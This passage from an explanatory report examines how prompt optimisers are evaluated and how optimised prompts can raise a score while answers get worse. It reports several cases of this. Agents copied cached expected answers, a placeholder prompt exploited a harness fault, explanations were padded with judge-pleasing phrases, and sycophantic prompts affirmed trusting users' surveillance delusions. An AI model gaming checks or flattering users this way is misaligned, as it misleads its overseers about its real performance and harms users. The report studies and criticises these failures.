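One search can't show how well the optimiser usually does. Three searches with different seeds give a rough idea of the spread, as they did for Lumer and colleagues. The museum should report all three held-out gains but use the validation scores to choose a prompt, because picking the best held-out result would again favour a prompt that scored well partly by luck.

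If the museum expects to change models, it should also test the prompt on a model that was not used in the search. If a language model scores the answers, a second judge from another company should score them too. Lumer and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge on 12 held-out tasks. The gain was 0.129 with the new judge and 0.069 with the original ones on the same tasks. This is mildly reassuring, but with 12 tasks the standard error is probably about 0.09, so the check could easily have missed a problem.

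The last decision is how many questions to hold out. When both prompts answer the same questions and each answer is either right or wrong, the usual formula is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

Here d is the share of questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong, and δ is the true gain. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If d is 0.10 and δ is 0.03, a gain of 3 points, then n is about 870.

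| Results that change | 3-point gain | 5-point gain | 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 80 |
| 25% | 2,180 | 780 | 190 |

In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, between 6% and 35% of test results changed, so 10% may be too low. The museum can estimate its own figure from the validation questions before deciding how many more to collect. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one painting provide less information than ten questions about ten paintings, so a set with many questions per painting needs to be larger.

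With 400 questions and 10% of results changing, the museum would detect a true 3-point gain slightly less than half the time, so a result that isn't statistically significant would be poor evidence that the prompt doesn't help.

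## How can a prompt score higher while the answers get worse?

A gain that holds on new questions can still be false if the scoring rule credits bad answers, as the museum's citation check does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an extreme case from several months of running prompt optimisers on legal documents and code.

The task model was a judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness, and an optimiser rewrote its instructions. The objective was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's ratings and a set of reference ratings, so lower was better. One rewrite replaced the whole rating guide with a placeholder that read "Core Rubrics". Without the guide, the model returned prose with none of the expected ratings. The harness, the software that runs the model and calculates its score, couldn't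 parse this and silently filled in 3 for every rating. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser accepted the broken prompt as its new best.

### How a constant beats a judge

Suppose the museum has a model and a curator each rate the same five answers from 1 to 5. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Curator | Model | Model's error | Constant | Constant's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
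| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

The constant has a third of the model's error and matches the curator exactly on three answers, while the model matches on one. But the constant gives all five answers a 3, so it carries no information about any of them and can't help a museum find the ones to fix. Although the model is a poor judge, it did rate the best answer above the worst, so it could help a little.

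For a constant rating c and curator's ratings h₁ to hₙ, the error is

error(c) = (1/n) Σᵢ |hᵢ − c|

This is smallest when c is the median of the curator's ratings, which is 3 here. A constant at the median has an error only because the curator's ratings vary. The model's error also comes from its leniency (it rates 0.8 points too high on average) and its inconsistency. Subtracting 1 from all its ratings would correct most of the leniency, but the error would still be 1.0.

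This shortcut works only when the judge's error is larger than that of a constant score. In later experiments on 54 repositories, Wahi's judge had errors between 0.57 and 0.72. If a constant score of 3 still had an error of about 0.92 on that set, the placeholder would have scored worse than the judge.

### Where the score broke

Wahi records eleven failures and groups them by cause: a biased judge, a fault in the harness or metric, wrong reference labels, and exploitation by the optimiser or the agent. The placeholder belongs with the harness faults because the software turned the judge's plainly unusable output into a respectable score.

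The judge overrated code that looked tidy. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that kept allocating memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash the program. The expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 to a repository that had passwords written into the code and silently discarded errors, and described the error handling as defensive. When assessing contract reviews, the judge gave too much weight to a trivial error. It failed an agent for missing a stray semicolon, even though the agent had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal.

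Random mistakes of this kind would mostly add noise to the score, but a consistent bias is worse because the optimiser can raise the score by finding prompts whose answers fit the bias. Under this judge, a prompt that made a programming model write neater comments could score higher than one that made it release memory.

Wahi tried to correct the judge's leniency by rewriting its rating guide. Over four revisions, the number of exact matches with the reference ratings started at 25 of 54 and then stayed between 23 and 25. Having the judge write its explanation before its rating, with the guide unchanged, raised the number to 28. Wahi concludes that constraining the order of the output works better than giving the judge more advice. The evidence is weak, though, because the results come from single runs and the gain was only five matches over the previous version and three over the first.

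**Harness and metric faults.** One rewrite made an agent return a list of findings where the scoring script expected a single object. The script crashed, so correct answers could score zero. Another metric checked whether an agent had quoted the right part of a contract. It compared the set of words A in the agent's quotation with the set B in the reference:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

An answer passed if the overlap was at least 0.5. Suppose the reference passage contains 60 different words and the agent quotes only the sentence that matters, which contains 25 of them. The overlap is 25/60, or about 0.42, so the correct answer fails. A prompt that told the agent to copy whole clauses would score higher without finding any more violations.

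A prompt can score higher while its answers get worse if the reference labels are wrong. In one case, software converted reviewers' comments into labels. It marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the record, even if the comment described a violation. It therefore gave the label "compliant" to an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, so the agent matched the labels more often but became worse at its job.

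Melcer and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant harm from wrong reference answers on three reasoning datasets. Both results may be right. The faulty software made the same mistake each time, so the labels consistently supported one false rule. The optimiser could also delete specialist rules from the prompt, whereas a capable model can still solve a logic puzzle after reading bad advice.

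In one compliance task, a judge checked whether the agent's explanation agreed with a reviewer's. The optimiser exploited the judge by changing the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying violations.

The size of that jump is uncertain. Wahi's compliance suites contain at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% can only be 3 of 13, while 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. Unless Wahi combined several suites, the two percentages come from different numbers of cases. Wahi also reports that the agent's precision was unchanged, but gives no figures for it.

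The last case needed no change to the prompt. Some agents could open files, and their working folders contained results from earlier evaluations. Agents found these files and copied the expected answer word for word. Wahi deleted the old results, removed the agents' file tools, and compared the new runs with the earlier ones.

| Suite | Cases | With cached answers | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
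| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

The contract suite accidentally included a case that an agent could pass only by cheating, because the reference answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Passing this case revealed which runs had cheated.

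Wahi treats 68.1% as the agent's true ability on that suite, but some of the drop from 100% may reflect missing tools. In the clean runs, the agents lost their file tools as well as the answers, and in at least one clean baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt included an instruction to read a file the agent could no longer open. Cached answers also make optimisation pointless, because if every prompt scores 100%, there is no way to tell from the scores which one is better.

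All of this comes from one author's account of private systems that nobody else can inspect. The suites have between 9 and 100 cases, most of them fewer than 20, and the pass rates come from single runs with one family of models. For 39 of the 54 repositories, the reference ratings come from a model that Wahi's team had tuned to agree with engineers' ratings of the other 15. The account is also inconsistent in places. For example, Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the placeholder prompt, but also lists the incident among the automatic rejections. These incidents are good evidence that such failures can happen, but not of how often they do, because Wahi recorded them while working on other things and didn't search for them systematically.

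### An experiment with scores that reward bad answers

An experimenter who designs the flaw in advance can measure the score and the true quality separately. Biddulph and Carroll did this in summer 2025 at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, they describe three environments with deliberately exploitable rewards:

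- In Hinted MMLU, the model answers multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint when there is one and answering correctly when there isn't.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about doubtful ideas. Notes from past conversations show that some users check advice with professionals and others trust AI uncritically. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users only.
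- In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases (rock and roll, then roll the dice) and criticises its own links. A language model grades the result. Honest criticism can lose points, so the reward favours claiming that every link is sound.

The researchers ran GEPA in each environment and also trained models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. To find out whether a person could spot the exploit by reading, they looked for it in GEPA's optimised prompts and in the trained models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

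GEPA found the exploits and wrote them into its prompts. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt instructed the model to search the notes for signs of scepticism or blind trust. If users believed that their tiles were tracking them, the model would tell the sceptical ones that there was no scientific evidence for this, and the trusting ones that industrial surveillance was real and they weren't paranoid.

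According to the researchers' summary, which doesn't give a percentage, a "significant majority" of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit. Trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently. This difference appeared in all three environments. In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to trust.

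The comparison favours prompts in two ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, so a trained model had little need to mention them. They also compared standing instructions with reasoning about individual cases. GEPA has to put a strategy into words for the task model to follow, while reinforcement learning can store it in the weights. The result is still useful to someone who has just run an optimiser and is deciding whether to read the prompt.

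Next, they had a language model delete the text that described the exploit. The measured reward generally fell, the true reward rose and the model hacked less often. This is better evidence of cause than anything in the field report, because only the prompt changed. The rest of the prompt often contained useful advice, so deleting the exploit didn't erase the whole gain.

After deletion, the remaining text sometimes still caused some hacking. In Hinted MMLU, some hints looked like a grading script. A prompt that only called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, advice to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model support users' delusions. Neither line describes an exploit, and a reviewer could easily mistake the jargon line for style advice.

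An optimised prompt may also omit a hack that the model already performs. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism before optimisation, so the prompt didn't need an instruction to skip it. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the original request for self-criticism before they could study the hack.

In two of the three environments, none of GEPA's prompts earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing GEPA sample outputs from a trained model partly closed the gap. Some strategies may be hard to express in words, and reading prompts would not reveal those. The study shows what GEPA does with a flawed score, but not how common such scores are, because all three rewards were faulty by design.

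### Changing the requirements to pass the test

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) looked for shortcuts in prompts optimised for a score that nobody had designed to be exploited. They took 148 prompts from IFEval, each of which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. IFEval prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. The optimisers rewrote each prompt separately to make the model pass more reliably.

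Some rewrites changed what the original prompt required. TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Others reduced a 300-word limit to 200, or banned words that the original allowed. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking and used GPT-4.1 to detect it, taking the majority verdict of three runs.

| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Passed all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | none, by selection |
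| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% |

In PrefPO, the researchers' own optimiser, one language model compares the outputs of two prompts without seeing the prompts, and another rewrites the losing prompt. TextGrad's prompts were flagged more than twice as often as PrefPO's, yet only three more of its 148 prompts passed all 20 attempts. PrefPO-Minimal also tells the rewriting model to change as little as possible, which reduced the flags slightly further, but about ten fewer prompts passed than with PrefPO.

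The rate for the original prompts shows that GPT-4.1 raises many false alarms, since no optimiser had touched them. Suppose it catches every real case and wrongly flags 12.8% of the rest. If h is the true share, then

flagged share = h + 0.128 × (1 − h)

This gives about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. The false-alarm rate may be higher for TextGrad, though, because its prompts averaged nearly 15 times the length of the originals, which gave GPT-4.1 far more text that it could wrongly flag. GPT-4.1 usually returned the same verdict all three times, but that doesn't show the verdicts were correct. People rated a sample of the prompts for readability, but nobody checked the hacking verdicts.

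These percentages also measure how many prompts are suspicious, not how many answers are bad. A text with exactly 65 sentences still meets the original requirement of at least 50, and the rewritten prompt adds a safety margin for a model that counts badly. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions make the writing worse in ways the test can't detect. That is plausible for a story padded to 65 sentences, but they didn't compare the quality of the texts. A prompt like this is therefore only a suspected false shortcut, whereas an instruction to cite entry 1 in every answer, as in the museum example, would be a clear one.

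### Weights, selection and prompts compared

Prompts seem safer to optimise than weights, since a prompt is readable and the model stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) examines that idea mathematically by comparing prompt optimisation with two other ways to raise a score. Training changes the weights, while selection, or best-of-n, draws n answers from an unchanged model and returns the one that scores highest.

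The comparison builds on the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which traces reward hacking to compression: a score condenses a rich goal into a limited signal, and optimisation then favours whatever the signal gets wrong. Wahi writes J for the average true quality of a model's answers and Ĵ for their average measured score. The gap between them is

g = Ĵ − J

The change in behaviour is measurable too. If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ before the change and qᵢ after it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence for one question is

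d = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

This is zero when nothing has changed, and Wahi averages it over questions. If the scoring error on individual answers, measured score minus true quality, stays within a range of width M, then

|change in g| ≤ M √(d/2)

So a small change in behaviour can add only a little to the gap. The formula applies to all three methods, but people who optimise prompts rarely know d. They usually limit the length of the prompt or the number of edits, but neither limits d, because one added line can change most of a model's answers and a page of advice may change hardly any.

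Whether a change in the answer probabilities is harmful depends on whether it makes an overrated answer more likely, not on its size. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers, all worthless, where the scoring rule wrongly gives the second answer 1 point and the others 0. The gap between score and quality starts at 1/3. Moving to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is a large change (d = 0.280), but it reduces the gap to 0.15. Moving to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is a change about twenty times smaller (d = 0.013), but it widens the gap to 0.40.

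A second example has five possible answers and two faulty scoring rules.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The best answer is c. Rule A overrates d and e, which the model rarely gives, and rule B overrates a, which it gives half the time. With selection under rule A, Wahi's formula gives these averages:

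| Answers drawn | Measured score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both columns rise at first, because drawing more answers makes it more likely that one of them is c. After about eight draws, the bad answers d and e begin to crowd out c. By 100 draws, the true quality is below its starting value, but the measured score has kept rising, so someone watching only that score would see no reason to stop.

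The square-root bound is loose in this example. For eight draws, d is at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.20, and the scoring errors under rule A have a range of 1. The bound therefore allows the gap to grow by up to √(1.20/2), or about 0.78, while the actual growth is about 0.10.

Wahi represents training by a formula that can move probability freely among the five answers. Prompting can only shift it along one fixed direction, by a limited amount. At each method's strongest setting, the true quality is:

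| Method | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.60 | 0.04 |

An optimisation method with a limited range is safe only if the answers that the score overrates are outside that range. Prompting does best under rule A because its limited range keeps most of the probability away from e. Under rule B, the overrated answer is already common, so a limited shift is enough to reach it. The measured score rises from 0.75 to 0.87, while the true quality falls almost to zero, further than it does with training.

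The rankings in this table depend on choices Wahi made for illustration. Real prompts don't move probability along a single line, and with a higher limit the prompting method would also have ended up at e under rule A. The example disproves the claim that prompts are always safer to optimise, but it can't show which method is safer in practice.

Experiments haven't ranked the methods consistently either. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) measured the share of loopholes each method found in sets of regulations. On historical regulations, reinforcement learning found 61% and the better of two prompt optimisers found 53%. On fictional regulations with planted loopholes, the same prompt optimiser found 59%, best-of-n 61% and reinforcement learning 52%. But the 52% probably understates what reinforcement learning can find, because a model trained on the historical regulations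 beat the one trained directly on the fictional ones by more than 15 points at its best checkpoint.

### Why new questions don't expose a faulty score

In Wahi's notation, the gain that a held-out test estimates is

change in Ĵ = change in J + change in g

Testing on new questions removes most of the effect of luck and memorised answers, but it doesn't remove the change in g, because the scoring rule is the same. A larger held-out set gives a more precise estimate of the change in Ĵ, but it doesn't bring Ĵ closer to J.

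Each of the field report's faults can also affect the held-out set. A judge that gives higher scores to certain phrases will do the same for new explanations. The harness will also fill in 3 for new repositories, which will score well if their reference ratings centre on 3. The same faulty software processes the labels for new contracts. If the folder holds cached results for the held-out cases, the agent can copy those too.

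The table shows how overfitting and false shortcuts fare on new questions and under an expert's regrading.

| What raised the score | New questions, same scoring rule | Same questions, expert regrades the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised correct answers | gain disappears | gain remains |
| Lucky choice of prompt | gain disappears | gain remains |
| Stock phrases | gain remains | gain disappears |
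| Constant rating of 3 | gain remains | expert finds no usable ratings |
| Rules deleted to match wrong labels | gain remains if the new labels have the same fault | gain turns into a loss |

A lucky prompt passes the expert's check because it answered those particular questions correctly. To detect both problems, the museum needs new questions and a separate way of grading the answers.

Wahi's best evidence of a real improvement comes from the largest suite, 100 cases of contract editing. Optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones, and Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. A language model also judged the edits in both sets, so a prompt that merely led the model to use phrases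 the judge scores highly could have produced both gains.

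## Is the single number itself the problem?

Every false shortcut described so far raised a single number, but a single number can still be good enough for choosing between candidate prompts. An optimiser also uses its score to show the proposer model what went wrong, and a single number can be useless for that. If two of the museum's prompts score 0.61 and 0.67, the optimiser can keep the higher-scoring one, but the 0.67 doesn't show the proposer whether the remaining failures come from broken JSON, wrong dates or bad citations.

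Agrawal and colleagues give GEPA a scoring function, which returns a number, and a feedback function, which adds text such as compiler errors. The text affects only what the proposer writes, and GEPA still uses the number to decide which prompts to keep. *Feedback Descent* (2025) similarly separates selection from feedback, but without a numerical score. An evaluator picks the better of two candidates and explains the choice in writing.

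Written feedback therefore can't fix a wrong scoring rule. Suppose the museum's model always cites entry 1, and a curator writes, "Entry 1 doesn't support this answer." The proposer adds an instruction to check the entry first, and the citations improve. But the scoring rule already counted the bad citations as correct, so the average score doesn't rise and GEPA discards the better prompt.

### Replacing the feedback with one number

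Lumer and colleagues tested how much the feedback matters to GEPA, using the research agent from their held-out experiment. The standard setup scored each report once on a fine scale and gave the proposer written feedback on each citation quality. Three variants each changed one thing: one used a coarse three-level scale, one scored each report three times, and one replaced the written feedback with a single aggregate number. They ran two searches per setup and used the standard scoring to test all the resulting prompts on the same 120 held-out tasks.

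| Setup | Validation gain | Held-out gain | Spread between searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| Three-level scale | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Scored three times | 0.109 | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| One number as feedback | 0.040 | −0.021 | 0.030 |

Finer or repeated scoring didn't increase the held-out gain, and scoring three times tripled the judge calls. With only two searches per setup, though, the first three rows differ too little to rank.

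Lumer and colleagues call feedback split by dimension "the causal ingredient" in the held-out gain, but in their limitations they describe the averages as only directional, which is closer to the evidence. The claim that a single number makes the agent worse rests on one search. Of the two single-number searches, one accepted no rewrite, so its true gain is 0, and the other must have lost about 0.042 to produce the average of −0.021. If scores vary between tasks as much as in the main experiment, the standard error on 120 tasks is about 0.03, so that loss could be chance.

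There is better evidence that written feedback produced a gain and the single number did not. If the spreads are standard deviations, an assumption that fits the two single-number searches, the other six searches gained between about 0.02 and 0.14. All six beat both single-number searches. If the feedback made no difference, the single-number searches would take the bottom two places one time in 28. But that calculation pools three different setups. When the single-number searches are compared with the standard setup alone, the difference is 0.096, with a 95% range from about −0.05 to 0.24. The range is wide because the comparison includes only four searches.

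The single-number variant also removed two things at once, the breakdown by quality and the judges' written reasons. *optimize_anything* (2026) tested the effect of the breakdown alone on a prompt for analysing facility support requests. The final prompt scored 86.3 on the test set when the search used sub-scores as well as the overall score, and 82.5 when it used only the overall score. The search without sub-scores needed about 600 runs to reach a validation score that the other reached within 100. A single number may therefore slow the search without stopping it, and the 240 runs that Lumer and colleagues allowed may have been too few.

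Adding text to the scores doesn't always help. *MoMHa* (2026) compared three kinds of feedback on an artificial text-classification task. The best accuracy during the search was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with full records of each run. According to the paper, the summary probably hid which of several model calls had failed. All three figures are the best of many attempts, so they include some luck.

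### Chess prompts chosen by score alone

Some optimisers do well with only a number. In the chess study, one simple method tries random sets of worked examples and keeps the set that scores best. It raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's accuracy to 33.2%, while GEPA, with written feedback, reached 27.0%. GEPA did best on four other models. The Flash Lite result doesn't contradict the experiment with the research agent, because random search only has to choose between candidates, while GEPA has to work out a correction and write it down.

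The chess optimisers also differ in which parts of the prompt they edit, and this probably explains the Flash Lite result better than their feedback does. The four that can add worked examples scored between 32.4% and 33.9% on that model. One of them, SIMBA, uses written comparisons as well as scores. COPRO and GEPA, which rewrite only the instructions, scored 29.1% and 27.0%.

COPRO, which learns only from scores, is therefore the closest match to GEPA. If a search that changed nothing counts as no gain, GEPA beat COPRO on six of the eight models, but its average lead over all eight was less than half a point. GEPA led by about 1.5 points on both Jev and DeepSeek, which is large compared with the variation between runs. COPRO's lead on Flash Lite is not large by that comparison, because its three runs there varied widely.

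This is weak evidence in favour of written feedback, because Lesort and colleagues ran each optimiser with its recommended settings without equalising the budgets, and GEPA also searches differently from COPRO. After a legal but wrong move, the feedback to the proposer was only a stock reminder to reconsider checks, captures, threats and replies, sometimes with the expected move.

### When one quality pays for another

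The number used for choosing has a different weakness when it combines several qualities. Suppose the museum's staff now open the cited entries, so they can measure both the percentage of correct answers, a, and the percentage of citations that support the answer, c. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

score = w × a + (1 − w) × c

Here w is the weight on correct answers. With equal weights (w = 0.5), a loss of one point in correct answers costs nothing if supported citations rise by one point. These figures are invented:

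| Prompt | Correct answers | Supported citations | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 80% | 70% | 75 |
| A | 72% | 90% | 81 |
| B | 82% | 76% | 79 |
| C | 90% | 66% | 78 |

With equal weights, prompt A scores highest, even though it would give eight more visitors in every hundred a wrong answer than the initial prompt would. When w is above about 0.57, prompt C scores highest, but its citations are worse than the initial prompt's. Prompt B is the only one that improves both answers and citations, but it doesn't score highest at any value of w.

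A Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every quality. Here it contains A, B and C, and it excludes the initial prompt because B is better on both counts. The front keeps B available, but someone still has to choose among the three. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that a weighted sum can't reach some engineering designs on the front, and that the front doesn't select a design.

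The museum can use a hard constraint to choose between the prompts. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* (2026) describes the general method, which is to set a limit on every quality but one and optimise that one. If the museum requires at least 80% correct answers and maximises supported citations, it gets prompt B.

*CRAFT* (2026) found a similar effect in real searches for prompts that were both accurate and short. It tried weighted sums with 30%, 50% and 70% of the weight on accuracy, and each often found only a narrow part of the Pareto front. Changing the weight afterwards can't recover prompts that the search has already discarded.

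The score that Lumer and colleagues used also allows trade-offs. For a correct report, it weights working links at 0.25, relevance at 0.30, factual support at 0.30 and numbering at 0.15. A report with perfect links, relevance and numbering scores 0.70, about the average for the initial prompts, even if none of its citations supports its claim.

Despite its name, Genetic-Pareto doesn't prevent such trade-offs by default. Its Pareto front is based on how prompts score on each example rather than each quality, and an example's score may itself be a weighted sum of several qualities.

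### Putting a price on each error

Sometimes the trade-off is deliberate. Susnjak (2026), in *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, applied GEPA to screening for systematic reviews, which try to gather all the research on a question. The model reads a title and abstract and decides whether to include the study. Someone will read a wrongly included study and reject it, but a wrongly excluded one drops out of the review. The protocol orders the errors accordingly:

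- A correct decision scores 1.
- A wrong inclusion scores 0.4.
- A wrong exclusion or an invalid label scores 0.
- A correct decision without short reasons in the required form scores at most 0.6.

The proposer also receives a written explanation of each error. GEPA can rewrite the instructions around the review's inclusion criteria, but not the criteria themselves.

Susnjak tested this on one review of software research, with Qwen-2.5-7B as the task model and 1,076 held-out records. At the smallest of four search budgets, recall, the share of relevant studies the model included, rose by 0.042. Precision, the share of included studies that were relevant, fell by 0.028. The score, leaving aside the check on reasons, rose by only 0.003. The model included about 28 additional relevant studies and about 41 additional irrelevant ones. Since each irrelevant study included loses 0.6 points, the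 net gain is 28 − 41 × 0.6 = 3.4 points over 1,076 records, or 0.003 per record. These figures are averages over five searches, which varied so much that even the rise in recall could be due to chance.

The near-zero change in score hides a real difference in the studies reviewers would receive. It also shows that the score penalises missing one relevant study as much as wrongly including 1.7 irrelevant ones. Many review teams would read far more irrelevant studies than that to avoid missing a relevant one. Susnjak calls the value of 0.4 a policy choice and advises teams to report it, try other values and publish recall and precision separately.

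However, raising the 0.4 too far would favour a prompt that included every record. About 62% of the records were relevant, so such a prompt would be right on 62% and earn partial credit on the other 38%. By the published averages, it would outscore the initial prompt if a wrong inclusion earned more than about 0.72. Susnjak's guidance lists values from 0.7 to 0.9 for teams that put recall first. A score can therefore rank the errors correctly and still reward a false shortcut. A team could instead require a minimum recall and maximise precision among the prompts that meet it.

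### Optimising several criteria at once

If one number hides too much, the optimiser could work on each criterion separately and combine the results. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) tried this for a judge that rates news summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. The initial instruction for each criterion was just "Rate from 1 to 5". They measured success by the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings, which is 1 if both rank the summaries the same way and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

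They adapted TextGrad into five versions. In four, the judge rated all four criteria with one prompt, and the versions differed in whether TextGrad's criticism, advice and rewriting steps handled the criteria separately or together. The fifth optimised a separate prompt for each criterion. They ran each version with and without a rule rejecting any rewrite that increased the average error on a validation set. This gave ten configurations, and they ran three searches in each.

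Eight of the ten configurations with Qwen3 models used one prompt for all the criteria. Six of those eight never beat the initial prompt at any of 12 steps. The other two gained 0.007 and 0.012, little more than the initial prompt's score varied between configurations. The two configurations with separate prompts gained 0.031 with the rejection rule and 0.015 without it. These gains are probably overestimates, because each comes from the step that scored best on the evaluation data.

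Darshan and Divekar offer two explanations. One is that advice becomes vague when a single call covers all four criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how closely each piece of advice focused on one criterion, and the average fell from 9.0 out of 10 to 3.7. But Claude was instructed to give low marks to advice that mostly addressed other criteria, so even excellent advice about all four would have scored badly. Two of the four shared-prompt versions kept the advice separate, and they did no better.

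The other explanation, that good instructions can interfere with each other, has more direct support. Darshan and Divekar took the best instruction found for each criterion and put all four into one prompt. The average correlation was 0.220, compared with 0.305 for the separately optimised prompts and 0.284 for the initial one. Five other ways of picking the instructions also did worse than the initial prompt. Darshan and Divekar suspect that long instructions crowd out short ones, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the one for relevance still had about four. They didn't test this with instructions of equal length.

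The failure may be limited to weaker models. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek V4 models and the rejection rule, all five versions improved. Separate prompts gained the most (0.117) but still finished last, rising from 0.287 to 0.403. The four shared-prompt versions started at about 0.38 and ended between 0.409 and 0.429.

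## What happens to requirements the score leaves out?

A weighted score can balance two qualities only if it measures both, and most prompts contain requirements that the score doesn't measure. The museum's prompt might tell the model to keep answers under 20 words and to say so when the catalogue entries don't contain the answer. The scoring program might check only whether the answer is right. If a rewritten prompt makes the model ignore those instructions, the score may not change.

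Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested whether this happens. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs. Their main hypothesis was that GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad would each break at least one unscored requirement more often than they repaired it. They checked what the model produced with the optimised prompts, whereas Singhal and colleagues had looked for problems in the text of such prompts.

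Han and Kim used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the proposer on three tasks: HotpotQA, the reading test SQuAD 2.0, and IFEval. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. They removed those two paragraphs from 150 of the 450 test questions, so the right response to these was to decline to answer. Half of the 400 SQuAD test questions were also unanswerable. They ran each optimiser three times on each task, with at most 500 calls to the task model per run, and let it rewrite only the instructions.

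On the two question-answering tasks, the optimisers received only exact match, the share of answerable questions where the model's answer matched the reference. The initial prompt also stated these requirements, which a program checked:

| Requirement | What the program checked |
|---|---|
| Format | the whole output is one JSON object with the right keys |
| Citation (HotpotQA only) | every cited title appears in the input, and answerable questions have at least one citation |
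| Abstention | the answer to an unanswerable question is "UNANSWERABLE" |
| Length | the answer has at most 20 words |

The citation check has the same weakness as the museum's check, because it accepts a real title even if the paragraph with that title doesn't support the answer. On IFEval, the score left out the success rate for each of nine groups of instructions.

Two other rules mattered a great deal. On the question-answering tasks, the model could write at most 200 tokens per response. To score everything except format, the program used the first JSON object it found anywhere in the output. If it found none, exact match was 0 and the output counted as violating every other requirement that applied.

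### Counting new violations and repairs

Han and Kim compared the initial and optimised prompts question by question. A new violation is a question where the output met a requirement with the initial prompt but violates it with the optimised one. A repair is the reverse. For n test questions,

net regression = (new violations − repairs) / n

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for an image that an old model classified correctly and its replacement gets wrong.

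The two counts are worth reporting separately because they can largely cancel out. If a new prompt breaks the citations on 12 of the museum's 100 test questions and repairs them on 10 others, the net regression is only 2 percentage points, even though 22 answers changed and 12 of those got worse.

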